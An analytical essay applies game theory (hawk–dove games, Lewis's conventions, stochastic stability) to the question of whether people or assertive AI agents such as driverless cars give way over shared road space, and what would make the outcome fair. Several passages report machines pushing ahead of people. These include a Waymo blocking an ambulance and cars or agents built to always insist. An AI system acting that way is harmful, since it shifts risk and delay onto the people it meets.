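# Which conventions emerge when assertive AI agents share resources with people

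## The question of who gives way

When two parties want the same gap in traffic, stretch of pavement or place in a queue, one has to let the other go first. Between people, shared habits settle most of these encounters without a word. Driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents now share these spaces, and the companies that build them decide how readily they yield. An assertive agent goes first more often than a considerate person would in its place. If many machines rely on people to stand aside, people may get used to doing so, and deference (giving way to a party that one could have made wait) may change from an occasional courtesy into an expectation. Researchers have studied parts of this process, but nobody has yet observed all of it.

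Suppose a cyclist and a driverless car are approaching each other on a street that a builder's skip has narrowed to the width of one vehicle. No sign gives either of them priority, and they will reach the gap at the same time. Each can insist by continuing or give way by stopping before it. If both insist, they collide. If one stops, the other goes straight through and the one who stopped loses a few seconds. Tomorrow the cyclist will meet another car of the same make at the same skip, and will remember some of what happened today.

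### One encounter as a game

Game theorists call this situation the hawk–dove game, or chicken. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used it to study how animals behave in contests. Write V for the value of the resource and C for the cost of injury. Two parties that both insist have an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so each can expect (V − C)/2. Two that both hold back settle the matter peacefully, again with even chances, which is worth V/2 to each. Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, works through the case V = 2 and C = 10. With those numbers the encounter at the skip looks like this, the cyclist's payoff coming first in each cell:

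| | Car insists | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist insists** | −4, −4 | 2, 0 |
| **Cyclist gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The units are arbitrary, and only the size of V relative to C matters. A convenient measure of the harshness of conflict is 1 − V/C, which is 0.8 here. Strictly speaking, the car's payoff belongs to its passengers and the company that runs it.

A best reply is the action with the highest payoff against what the other party does. If the car stops, the cyclist does best to go, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If the car goes, the cyclist does best to stop, for 0 instead of −4. The car's best replies are the same with the roles exchanged. An equilibrium is a combination in which each action is a best reply to the other, so neither side could gain by changing its action alone. The table has two equilibria that involve no chance. In one, the cyclist goes and the car stops;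 in the other, the reverse. Both stopping is not an equilibrium, because either party would do better to go.

Each side's best reply depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the cyclist thinks the car will insist with probability p. Insisting is then worth −4p + 2(1 − p) to the cyclist and giving way is worth 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 0.2, which is V/C. If the cyclist expects the car to insist even slightly more than one time in five, the cyclist's best reply is to stop.

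In a third equilibrium, each side insists at random one time in five. This is the outcome when neither has any cue about who should give way, and it is wasteful. Out of 25 encounters, on average, they clash in one and both stop in 16, and each side's payoff averages 0.8. Real streets are probably worse, because the table counts no loss when both stop. In December 2025, three driverless Waymo taxis blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two appeared to have hit each other, the third had stopped short of them, and the residents behind could not get out, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*.

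The numbers in the table are illustrative, and no one has measured V or C at a builder's skip. There is better evidence for the structure of the game. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) found that *sequential* chicken, in which the parties choose repeatedly as they approach each other, can explain how pedestrians behaved towards a real autonomous vehicle in a controlled setting. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a test for AI systems, includes a yielding standoff framed as chicken, in which the other party's disposition is hidden.

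### How a habit holds itself in place

The cyclist and the car lack a shared expectation about who goes first. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of how people come to share one in *Convention* (1969). He called a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do. People can arrive at a convention without ever agreeing to it. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and the two parties couldn't reconnect if both rang back or both waited. Residents soon fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. A habit of leaving it to the person called, the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet would have worked nearly as well once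 enough people followed it.

Several conventions are possible in the same situation, and each sustains itself once it is in force. Past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that expectation is their reason to conform again. The law may back a convention that would survive without it. Lewis thought that he would drive on the left, with or without a highway patrol, if he expected everyone else to do so. The economist Robert Sugden made a similar point about Britain in *Spontaneous Order* (1989), observing that even people who willingly break the law on drunken driving usually keep to the left.

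The two sides' interests conflict more at the gap in the road than in the telephone example, which matters for fairness. Lewis had in mind situations where interests mostly coincide. He required a "coordination equilibrium", in which nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. The payoffs in the table don't meet that condition. When the cyclist goes and the car waits, the car's side gets 0, but it would have got 1 if the cyclist had stopped as well. No rule about who yields at the skip is therefore a convention by Lewis's strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Sugden and others think this definition is too narrow and drop the requirement about other people's actions. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) likewise requires only an equilibrium that everyone expects where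 more than one is possible. In this wider sense, a convention is a regular way of acting in a recurring situation that each person follows because others are expected to follow it. Such a convention can be stable even if one side would prefer a different one.

### Four ways to settle the gap

Maynard Smith and Parker were mainly interested in contests where the two parties differ in some visible way, such as having found the resource first. They showed that this difference can settle the contest even if it has no bearing on who needs the resource or who would win a fight. With perfect information, a rule that the discoverer insists and the latecomer retreats is stable, and so is the opposite rule. If the parties are instead a person and a machine, the two rules become a people-first convention, in which machines give way, and a machine-first convention, in which people do, and the mathematics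 of the table favours neither.

However, the substitution makes the roles permanent. In the biologists' model, any animal may be the discoverer in one contest and the latecomer in the next, so members of a stable population win half their contests. A cyclist never becomes the car, so any advantage that comes with being a machine never passes to the person.

First come, first served avoids this because the parties do not always keep the same roles. Sugden, in a passage quoted by Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, described a bridge on his way to work that was too narrow for two vehicles. The first time he faced the problem, he expected the nearer driver to have the right of way, by analogy with queues, and he was right. The rule is weakest where the parties cannot tell who was first. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when information about the difference between the parties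 is imperfect, as it is when a cyclist and a car each have reason to judge themselves nearer.

Turn-taking, in which the parties alternate in giving way, needs either a memory of who yielded last or a signal that both can see, such as a traffic light. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, compare a turn-taking rule with what they call a caste rule, for a game with more players than places. Under turn-taking, the players who are owed the most favours win next, while under caste, the lowest-ranked players lose every round. In their analysis, both rules are stable because a player who abandons either one while the others follow it gains nothing, so stability is not evidence that a rule is fair. They note that both rules can also work in two-player chicken.

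On the table the candidates come out as follows, in average payoff per encounter:

| Pattern | Person | Machine's side |
|---|---|---|
| People first | 2 | 0 |
| Machines first | 0 | 2 |
| Turn-taking | 1 | 1 |
| First come, first served, if each is first half the time | 1 | 1 |
| No convention, each insisting one time in five | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Which pattern a population falls into depends on where it starts and what happens early on. Sugden thought that the conventions that become established are those that spread fastest, before any rival has a following. Economists later turned such ideas into formal models such as adaptive play, in which people respond to a sample of past encounters and occasionally make mistakes. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, traces this work back to Lewis. The early forecast for driverless cars was that they would give way to people. In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball,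 a planning scholar, argued that cars built to avoid risk would let pedestrians cross "with impunity" and would lose time in city traffic as a result. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* summarises his prediction. It assumed that the cars would stay cautious, but Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively.

### Assertive, unlawful and efficient

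Being assertive is different from breaking the rules, though the two are easy to confuse. A car that always takes its legal right of way in slow traffic, where most drivers would occasionally let somebody in, is assertive but lawful. A car that crosses a solid line to leave a cyclist more room is deferring to the cyclist, even though it breaks a rule. At the skip there is no rule to break, so legality is no guide to whether the car was pushy.

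*Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) selects the joint movement of two vehicles with the lowest total penalty, counting discomfort and right-of-way violations separately. At a T-junction, the heavy penalty for a violation makes obeying the rule the best solution. At an unsigned narrowing, with equal penalties on both sides, the nearer vehicle goes first because that is most comfortable for the pair, though a traffic sign can change the result. Always yielding can be inefficient. At a blocked lane in dense traffic, a car that stops to let one oncoming vehicle through may have to keep waiting as others follow it. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) treats this as a main obstacle to getting such courtesy accepted.

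That is a fair argument against unlimited deference, but a weak one for machine priority. The first four patterns in the table above each yield a total of 2 per encounter, so they are equally efficient as long as both sides value the gap equally. If one side values it more, efficiency can be a reason to let that side go first. A tram carrying a hundred people, for example, delays all of them if it stops for one pedestrian, and it cannot steer around anyone. An ambulance also has a strong claim to go first. In March 2026 a Waymo on its way to collect a rider blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). According to Motor1, a police officer eventually got in and drove the Waymo into a garage. The Waymo clearly should have yielded, but the ambulance's claim comes from the patient waiting for it, and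 would be the same whether a human or a computer was driving. An empty taxi going to a fare has no comparable claim to priority over a cyclist.

### What would make the outcome fair

Four things affect whether such a change is fair to people: the share each side gets in the long run, whether people are worse off than before the AI agents arrived, who bears the risk of a clash, and whether people can reverse the convention.

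Each side's share has to be counted over many encounters, because someone gives way in each one. Counting also reveals when a rule that looks neutral favours one side. Suppose going first is worth 2 and giving way is worth 0. If fast sensors and quick starts let machines reach the gap first 70 per cent of the time, first come, first served gives people an average of 0.6 per encounter and the machines' side 1.4, even though nobody jumps the queue. The machines' side includes people too, and a passenger's time counts, but a cyclist who gives way gets none of the time the passenger saves.

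How much people lose under a machine-first convention depends on how they shared the gap before. Suppose they shared it evenly among themselves, for an average of 1. If half of their encounters are now with machines that always go first, the average falls to 0.5. But Millard-Ball writes in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that on most streets pedestrians invariably yield to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose. On those streets, a machine-first convention might leave pedestrians little worse off than they were with human drivers, though it would still fail the test of shares.

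The risk of a clash adds to the harm and can also determine which conventions are possible. The −4 in the payoff table assumes that either party is equally likely to be hurt. If the cyclist is always the one hurt, the payoffs from a clash are −10 for the cyclist and 2 for the car. Insisting is then the car's best reply whatever the cyclist does, and the people-first equilibrium disappears. Real operators do face losses from collisions, through damages and lost permits. In this version of the game, those losses must reduce the car's payoff by more than 2 before giving way can be its best reply again.

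Conventions are hard to reverse for the same reason that they are stable. A lone cyclist who insists on going first when cars will not stop gets −4 instead of 0 and changes nobody's habits. People can change a convention together, as Sweden's drivers did when they moved from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, and a company can change how its whole fleet behaves with a software update, if it wants to or has to. People may also come to see a convention as morally right, which would make them less inclined to try to change it. Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, argues that a rule is likely to gain moral force when almost everyone follows it and each follower has an interest in the others following it too. First come, first served comes close to meeting these conditions, since it protects everyone some of the time from people who would push in. Someone who always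 waits for machines gets no such protection, so Sugden's argument is no reason to expect people to come to think machine priority is right, though they might keep waiting anyway because the cars will not stop.

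## How random errors select a convention

One cyclist who fails to wait cannot change a convention, but several who do so within a short time might, even if each was only being careless. In the early 1990s economists used this observation to develop a method for predicting which of several self-sustaining conventions a population will follow for most of its history. In the best-known version, H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players see only part of the past and sometimes make mistakes. If mistakes are rare enough, the players typically follow one particular convention almost all of the time.

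### Adaptive play

Young's learning rule, adaptive play, works like this for people and machines at the skip:

1. Chance brings together one person and one machine, each from a large population.
2. Both have access to a record of the last m encounters between people and machines.
3. Each takes a random sample from the record and notes how often the other side gave way.
4. Each treats that proportion as the probability that the other will give way now, and chooses the best reply.
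5. Occasionally, with a small probability ε, one of them acts at random instead.
6. The new encounter enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

The record stands for whatever people learn from their own experience and from each other. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) places this rule at a middle level of rationality. People adapt to what they expect of others, but they consider only the next encounter and do not try to steer the population. They depart from the best reply because they are inattentive, want to try something out, hold odd beliefs or have reasons that an observer cannot see. Young defends the short-sightedness by arguing that one individual in a large population can rarely change the course of events. He makes an exception for small, close-knit groups, where a prominent person can set an example. Adaptive play does not account for a company that controls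 thousands of cars, which has at least as much influence as such a person.

### Why the population settles

Even without errors, one convention or the other eventually takes hold. When a car stops for a cyclist, the record gains one more case of a car giving way and a person insisting. The next person then has, if anything, more reason to insist and the next car more reason to stop, so there is some chance that they will do the same. If this happens m times in a row, the record contains nothing else, so every sample looks alike and the best reply for both sides is to carry on. Such a run may be unlikely in any given week, but the chance keeps recurring until one happens, and without errors nothing can then undo it.

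This argument assumes that people look at only part of the record. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, gives the general condition, which is that the sample is small enough relative to the memory. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game*, prove that a weaker condition is enough for the hawk–dove game, namely that one of the two sides samples less than the whole record.

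Without such a limit, the two sides can cycle forever. Suppose V = 2 and C = 10, so that insisting is the best reply only if the other side gives way more than 80 per cent of the time, and both sides consult the full record of the last four encounters. If everyone gave way in all four, both sides insist and clash. The record then shows one clash in four, so both give way for the next four encounters, until the clash drops out of the record. Then they clash again. Random samples break this cycle because the two sides no longer change their minds at the same time.

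### Why it jumps, and how to count the errors

Once errors are possible, no convention is permanent. Most errors have no lasting effect. When a car insists by mistake, a few people see the incident in their samples, and it leaves the record m encounters later. But if enough errors happen close together, some best replies change, the changed replies enter the record, and the population can switch to the other convention without further errors.

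We can compare two conventions, A and B, by the smallest number of errors that could set off a jump out of each. If leaving A takes one error and leaving B takes four, the probability of a jump is roughly proportional to ε for A and ε⁴ for B, where ε is the probability of an error. If errors become ten times rarer, the jump out of A becomes ten times rarer and the jump out of B ten thousand times rarer. As ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time that the population spends in B therefore approaches 100 per cent, wherever it started, which makes B the stochastically stable convention.

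Suppose two people who meet on a towpath each get 3 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and nothing otherwise. Keeping left is the best reply whenever others do so more than a quarter of the time. If everyone samples eight encounters, two errors can move the population from right to left, but it takes six to move it back, so keeping left is stochastically stable. Economists call keeping left the risk-dominant equilibrium because it is the best reply to the wider range of expectations about the other person. Young's method selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in any two-by-two game of this kind.

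Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) reached a parallel result in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In their model, actions that are currently doing well spread through a finite population without any sampling from a record, while random "mutations" disturb the population in every period. Here too, the disturbances leave only a few of the possible equilibria in the long run, and players end up coordinating on the risk-dominant one.

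Some historical changes follow the pattern these models produce, a long period of stability and then a sudden shift. Young's 2015 review gives the example of foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and almost disappeared within a generation. He also notes that communities with little contact can settle on different norms by chance, so two cities with identical driverless cars might develop different customs about who waits. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that accidental errors caused them, because other causes could produce the same patterns.

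### When one side samples more

When the two populations at the skip have equal stakes and equal samples, the conventions are mirror images and take the same number of errors to leave, so counting errors does not determine which one is selected. Bilancini and colleagues break this tie by letting one population sample more past encounters than the other.

The cyclist's calculation at the skip works for any V and C. Let α be the share of sampled encounters in which the other side gave way. Insisting is then worth αV + (1 − α)(V − C)/2 and giving way αV/2, so insisting is the better reply when

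α > 1 − V/C.

The right-hand side, the harshness of conflict, is the threshold α\* here. Bilancini and colleagues call a conflict harsh if α\* is above 0.5 and mild if it is below. A player in a harsh conflict risks a clash only with a lot of evidence that the other side will yield, while a player in a mild conflict needs only a little.

Suppose that machines sample 20 encounters and people 5, and that the record holds at least 25. With V = 2 and C = 10, the threshold is 0.8. Under a people-first convention, every sampled car gave way. If one car insists by mistake and a person samples that encounter, only four of the person's five sampled cars gave way. That share is exactly at the threshold, so stopping is as good as going and the person may stop. If enough people stop while the incident is still in the record, machines begin to insist, so one error can be enough to end the convention.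 The convention can also end if people stop by mistake often enough that machines begin to insist, but this takes 16 errors, or 80 per cent of a machine's sample.

A machine-first convention is harder to leave. People could insist by mistake, but four of them must do so before a machine that samples 20 encounters finds that people give way only 80 per cent of the time. Or machines could stop by mistake, and that also takes four errors, because a person wants to see four cars in five give way before going. Repeating the count with V = 8 and C = 10, where the threshold is 0.2, gives the last column of this table:

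| Jump | Kind of error | Errors needed, V = 2, C = 10 | Errors needed, V = 8, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people first to machines first | Machines insist | 1 | 4 |
| From people first to machines first | People give way | 16 | 4 |
| From machines first to people first | People insist | 4 | 16 |
| From machines first to people first | Machines give way | 4 | 1 |

In each direction, only the route that needs the fewest errors matters. In the harsh conflict, it takes one error to reach the machine-first convention and four to leave it, so machines come first in the long run. In the mild conflict, the numbers are reversed and people come first. At each of these counts, a player is exactly indifferent about switching. If players switched only when they strictly preferred to, the counts would be two and five, and the conclusions would be the same.

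People react strongly to one unusual encounter because it makes up a fifth of their sample. Machines have four times as much data, so they react less. In a harsh conflict, the unusual encounter that matters is a refusal to stop. A car that refuses frightens people into giving way, while a person who does the same barely affects the machines. In a mild conflict, the encounter that matters is an unnecessary stop. When a car stops without having to, people start to insist, while machines are slower to exploit the same courtesy from a person. More data therefore helps a side in harsh conflicts by protecting it from being scared off, but makes it slow to seize an advantage when clashes do little harm.

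Extra data protects the machine-first convention only up to a point. If machines sampled 1,000 encounters instead of 20, it would take 200 people failing to yield by mistake to make machines start yielding, but four machines stopping by mistake would still be enough to make people stop yielding. The convention's advantage also shrinks as the conflict gets less harsh. At V = 4 and C = 10, with samples of 20 and 5 again, three errors are enough to overturn it, compared with two for the opposite convention.

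If the companies' software learns from more encounters than people do, and a clash is about equally bad for both sides, the model favours machines on the road and people on the pavement. The difference arises because a collision with a car is much worse than a few seconds' delay, while a bump from a slow delivery robot may not be. This is an inference from the mathematics, since nobody has measured how harsh either kind of encounter is or how many past encounters each side takes into account.

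### When a clash costs one side more

On the road, a clash usually harms one side much more than the other. Bilancini and colleagues extend the model to allow for this by giving each side its own V and C, and so its own threshold. If one side has less to lose from a clash, relative to what it stands to gain, and both sides take samples of the same size, the convention in which that side goes first is always stochastically stable.

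Suppose that going first is worth 2 to each side, and that in a clash the person loses 10 and the machine's side loses 2.5. The person's threshold is then 0.8 and the machine's is 0.2. If both sample ten encounters, two errors by either side can end a people-first convention. Two machines may insist by mistake, so that people back off, or two people may hold back by mistake, so that machines start to push through. Restoring the convention takes eight errors by either side. The model therefore implies that people will give way when they risk injury and machines risk a repair bill. These numbers are invented, and the model's authors do not discuss this case.

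Raising the operator's penalty for collisions is a remedy in the model when both sides have equal samples, once the conflict is harsher for the operator than for the person. It works less well if machines draw on much more data. Bilancini and colleagues find that as the larger sample grows without limit, only the harshness faced by the side with the smaller sample matters. Suppose the operator's penalty for a clash is 40, which makes its threshold 0.95, and machines sample 1,000 encounters while people sample 5. One mistaken machine can still bring down the people-first convention, and leaving the machine-first convention still takes four errors. The heavy penalty makes no difference because both shifts now depend on what people see in their own small samples.

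On this reasoning, making clashes less dangerous for people, for example by lowering speeds, would help more than penalties. But the conflict becomes mild for a person only when the harm from a clash is less than twice the value of going first, and any real injury does more harm than that. Penalties could still work in a way the model leaves out, if they persuade a company to program its cars to yield whatever people do.

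Both conventions in this game give the whole benefit to one side. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) includes a case with a middle option. Couples must agree on whether the man owns their property, the woman does, or both do. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the partner, joint ownership is worth 3 to each, and couples who cannot agree get nothing. When sole ownership by men is the convention, women will start to propose joint ownership if a quarter of men propose it by mistake. Returning to sole ownership by men would require three eighths of women to give up their share by mistake. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because a group that does badly under an unequal norm will abandon it after relatively few mistakes by the other side.

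Turn-taking would be the nearest counterpart at the skip. Young's result gives reason to hope for it where the two sides have the memory or signal it requires. But couples who disagree in his example simply get nothing, while a cyclist who disagrees with a car may get hurt, so putting up with an unfair convention is much safer than challenging it.

### How long a jump takes

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, and the convention it predicts may not emerge while the road and the company still exist or while the convention is still useful. Jumps look easy in the worked example because people sample only five encounters. If cars insist by mistake in one encounter in a hundred, about 5 per cent of samples of five contain at least one error. If people sampled fifty encounters, they would need to see ten errors, and only about seven samples in a hundred billion would contain that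 many.

Even when a jump between conventions needs only one error, it is very unlikely to follow from that error. Suppose the record holds 25 encounters, the convention is people-first, and one car insists by mistake. The next person has a one-in-five chance of sampling that encounter, and a person who samples it is indifferent, so gives way half the time. Machines will not begin to insist until they have seen 16 people give way. If no further errors help, the chance that 16 people do so before the mistake drops out of the record is less than one in ten billion. The theory can ignore such odds because they stay the same as ε shrinks, while the ratio of ε to ε⁴ grows without limit. At error rates that real people and machines might have, these odds matter as much as the number of errors required, so comparing one error with four does not settle which convention would be more common.

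In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) examined how long random errors take to move a population to the stochastically stable convention. He found that in a large population whose members all meet each other at random, history largely determines how people play over any realistic period. If people and driverless cars meet this way, the habits that form in the first years of a service could last for decades, even if a different convention is stochastically stable.

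His answer was that people often deal with only a few neighbours, and that change can then come much faster. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, explain why. If people are arranged in a ring and each responds only to those nearby, a new practice needs just a few adjacent adopters to take hold, because they reinforce one another's choice even while everyone else keeps the old practice. Such clusters form independently in many places and spread, so the expected wait for change stays below a fixed limit however large the ring is. In a random network, where neighbours' circles hardly overlap, the wait grows exponentially with the size of the network unless the new practice is far better than the old.

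Kreindler and Young also showed that change can be fast in any network if the gain is large enough and people make enough errors. When people depart from the old practice at least 5 per cent of the time and the new one is worth at least 150 per cent more, a majority adopts it in fewer than 80 periods on average, with each person getting about one chance to reconsider per period. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) later extended this kind of guarantee to a wider class of networks in *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*. Such guarantees do not hold for every game and every way of learning. According to *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, the time a population needs to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with its size, even when payoffs are very simple.

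These results answer the objection well when a new practice is better for everyone who adopts it. They help less at the skip, where a change from people first to machines first benefits one side at the other's expense. With equal stakes, neither convention has the kind of gain that Kreindler and Young's bound requires. The two sides also differ geographically. Pedestrians in one neighbourhood may well form a foothold, but cars from a single fleet drive all over a city with the same software.

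### Errors that are not random

Counting errors treats every mistake as about equally likely, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Newton (2008) reports a theorem by Bergin and Lipman (1996) that a modeller who may choose different error rates for different situations can make any stable convention prevail in the long run. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), whom Newton also discusses, restored much of Young's result by assuming that people take more care to avoid mistakes with worse consequences for them, but only under conditions that keep error rates within the same order of magnitude.

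The worked example shows what happens without such conditions. With V = 2 and C = 10, a car that insists by mistake when people are insisting gets −4 instead of 0, a loss of 4. A car that stops by mistake when people are giving way gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. If the probability of an error falls exponentially with the loss it causes, as in the logit rule that Kreindler and Young use, one error that loses 4 is about as unlikely as four errors that lose 1 each. Leaving the people-first convention is then no easier than returning to it, and the machines no longer gain an advantage from sampling more. Rounding aside, the two shifts are equally hard for any V and C that the two sides share. The claim that the better-informed side wins harsh conflicts therefore depends on mistakes being about as common when they are dangerous as when they are harmless, which is hard to believe of people crossing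 in front of cars.

Machine errors are unlikely to be independent either. One faulty update could make a whole fleet insist for a week, and the method would count that single fault as hundreds of separate errors. In the mild version of the example, the people-first convention looks safe because four cars would have to insist by mistake at about the same time to displace it, but cars that share a fault could easily do so.

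People deviate on purpose as well as by accident. Newton, in his 2018 paper on stable conventions, cites several experiments with coordination games in which departures from the best reply were partly intentional. Someone who steps out in front of a car on principle will probably do it again tomorrow, so random errors describe this behavior poorly.

### Machines that learn differently

In the model of Bilancini and colleagues, people and machines would reason in the same way and differ only in how much they sample. Classical game theory also credits every player with the same psychology of beliefs and desires. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that analysts cannot simply extend this assumption to encounters between people and AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that, unlike people, software agents might read each other's source code before they act, and their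 owners might reprogram their preferences. The paper leaves open whether economists need new equilibrium concepts for such players.

Simulations provide some evidence that the learning rule affects which convention emerges, even when the payoffs are the same. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired different kinds of simulated learner in the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both commit to a joint project but can each take a smaller, safe payoff alone. Most pairings, including some in which both players were simulated people, settled on the joint project. Pairs of AI learners settled on the safe payoff in every version of the game. The stag hunt doesn't involve one side giving way to the other, so the result doesn't show who would go first at the skip.

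Newton (2018) partly defends the theory. The same convention can still be stochastically stable when some players give best replies and others copy whoever is doing well, provided that every player's rule leans towards that convention. A rule leans towards convention A, roughly, if a switch to A is at least as likely as the mirror-image switch to B. The theorem covers games in which players want to match each other, and the hawk–dove game qualifies only after the labels on one side's actions are swapped. Applying the theorem to the skip would also require showing that the cars' software leans the same way as the people it meets. The software may not lean either way, because a company can decide how readily its cars yield and then leave the setting alone, however people respond.

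## Deliberate defiance and machines that never adapt

In adaptive play, departures from a convention are accidental and machines keep adjusting to what people do. If departures are deliberate instead, the prediction about which convention lasts can reverse, usually in favour of the smaller group. Defiance can achieve less when machines never adapt, because people gain nothing by standing firm against them.

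### Departures with a purpose

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) examines why very unequal conventions between men and women, ethnic groups or classes can last so long, even when they are inefficient and no formal institution supports them. Part of the explanation is that people who depart from a convention often do so deliberately, to get a better one for their own group. The paper does not discuss machines, so applying its mathematics to them is an inference.

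Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), an earlier draft of the article, uses bus seats in the segregated American South as an illustration. Under the unequal convention, Black passengers gave up their seats to white passengers. Under an equal one, whoever arrived first would keep the seat. A similar pair of rules could apply to a gap in the road: either machines always go first, or whoever arrives first does. Suppose that 100 people and 10 machines share a district and that each encounter pays as follows, with the person's payoff first:

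| | Machine follows unequal rule | Machine follows equal rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows unequal rule** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Person follows equal rule** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The paper calls this a contract game because neither side gets anything unless both follow the same rule. The equal rule is also more efficient here, with a total of 6 per encounter compared with 5.

Each side gives its best reply to what the whole of the other group is doing. Suppose the unequal rule is in force and a share s of people start to follow the equal one. A machine that keeps to the unequal rule then gets 4(1 − s) on average, and a machine that switches gets 3s. Switching pays once s is above 4/7, which takes 58 of the 100 people. Machines could also end the convention themselves. If a share t of them follow the equal rule, a person gets 1 − t by keeping to the old rule and 3t by switching. People therefore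 switch once t is above a quarter, which takes three of the ten machines. The same reasoning gives the two ways out of the equal convention:

| Change | Who departs | Number needed | In their own side's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal to equal | People | 58 of 100 | Yes |
| Unequal to equal | Machines | 3 of 10 | No |
| Equal to unequal | Machines | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Equal to unequal | People | 43 of 100 | No |

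If all departures from a convention are accidents, three machine errors end the unequal convention and eight end the equal one, so equality is stochastically stable. As in Young's example of couples and their property, the change starts with mistakes by the side that loses from it. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) point out in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* that under the standard theory, changes of convention in contract games always start this way.

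If nobody ever departs from a convention against their own side's interest, 58 of the 100 people must defy the unequal convention at about the same time to end it, while eight of the ten machines can end the equal one. The unequal convention is therefore stochastically stable. The machines need a larger share of their group, 80 per cent against 58, but a small group is much more likely to reach a large share by chance. If every person and machine independently defied the convention 30 per cent of the time, at least eight machines would do so together about once in 630 trials, and at least 58 people less than once in 100 million.

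With ten people and ten machines, six people could end the unequal convention, so equality would last longer even if all departures were deliberate. With fifteen people it would take nine, and the unequal convention would last longer. Departures do not have to be entirely deliberate either. In the example with 100 people, one departure against a group's own interest only has to be as rare as three in its favour.

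Two groups of equal size can still end up with an unfair contract. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Accidental departures select the contract that pays 12 and 20. Deliberate ones select 5 and 60, because the side that gets 60 has so much to lose that it settles for 20 only when three quarters of the other side hold out for 12. But those who get 12 will accept 5 once about 71 per cent of the other side insist on 60.

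Deliberate departures also remove the advantage that people had in mild conflicts when machines sampled 20 past encounters and people sampled 5. That advantage depended on machines stopping needlessly, which they never do if they depart only in their own side's interest. It then takes 16 insistent people to end a machine-first convention, but only 4 insistent machines to end a people-first one, so the better-informed side wins mild conflicts as well as harsh ones. Hwang and colleagues find a similar advantage for the better-informed side in their model, and suggest that it helped to preserve unequal gender norms where men could observe many households and women only a few.

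### How deliberate are real departures?

The 2017 draft cites an experiment by Lim and Neary in which players departed from their best reply 2.25 per cent of the time when that reply was also their preferred option, and 20.85 per cent of the time when it was not. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues gave players several ways to depart, and 83 per cent of departures could be interpreted as deliberate.

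They also found that the cost of a departure affected how often players made it. This works against the unequal convention, because defying it costs a person only 1, while defying the equal one costs a machine 3. In their theory, two groups of equal size end up with equal payoffs if departures are deliberate and costly ones are rarer. But the machines still win under the same rule when there are 100 people and 10 machines. The 58 people defying the unequal convention would lose 58 in total, while the eight machines defying the equal one would lose only 24, so the people's defiance is less likely.

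The historical evidence is suggestive. According to the draft, white citizens in more than 100 cities voluntarily desegregated lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The draft uses cases chosen to illustrate its theory and leaves precise tests to later work. Churches, unions and civil rights organisations helped to coordinate the protests, whereas in the model each person decides independently. Organisation makes it much easier to get 58 people to act at once. A company that runs all the machines can make eight of them depart from the convention together with a single decision.

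### Machines that always insist

In the contract game, 58 defiant people succeed because the machines then change their behaviour. A committed agent keeps to one action whatever others do, so defiance on the street cannot change it. People would have to pressure its owner or the authorities instead. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests that people may respond to AI systems that act as unrestrained hawks by regulating or disconnecting them.

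Until that happens, people have to live with the machines. In the hawk–dove game, again with V = 2 and C = 10, people who have no convention among themselves each insist one time in five (V/C = 0.2) and get 0.8 on average. Suppose that machines that always insist then arrive and make up a share p of the parties anyone might meet.

If people cannot tell the machines apart from other people, they can respond only to the average behaviour of everyone they meet. Let x be the rate at which people insist. The other party then insists with probability p + (1 − p)x. People are willing to mix the two actions only if this probability is 0.2, which gives

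x = (0.2 − p)/(1 − p).

People insist about 11 per cent of the time instead of 20 when machines make up a tenth of the population, and stop insisting altogether when machines make up a fifth. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, includes a case above that share, in which five resident agents meet three visitors that always play hawk. The residents need to play dove to score well.

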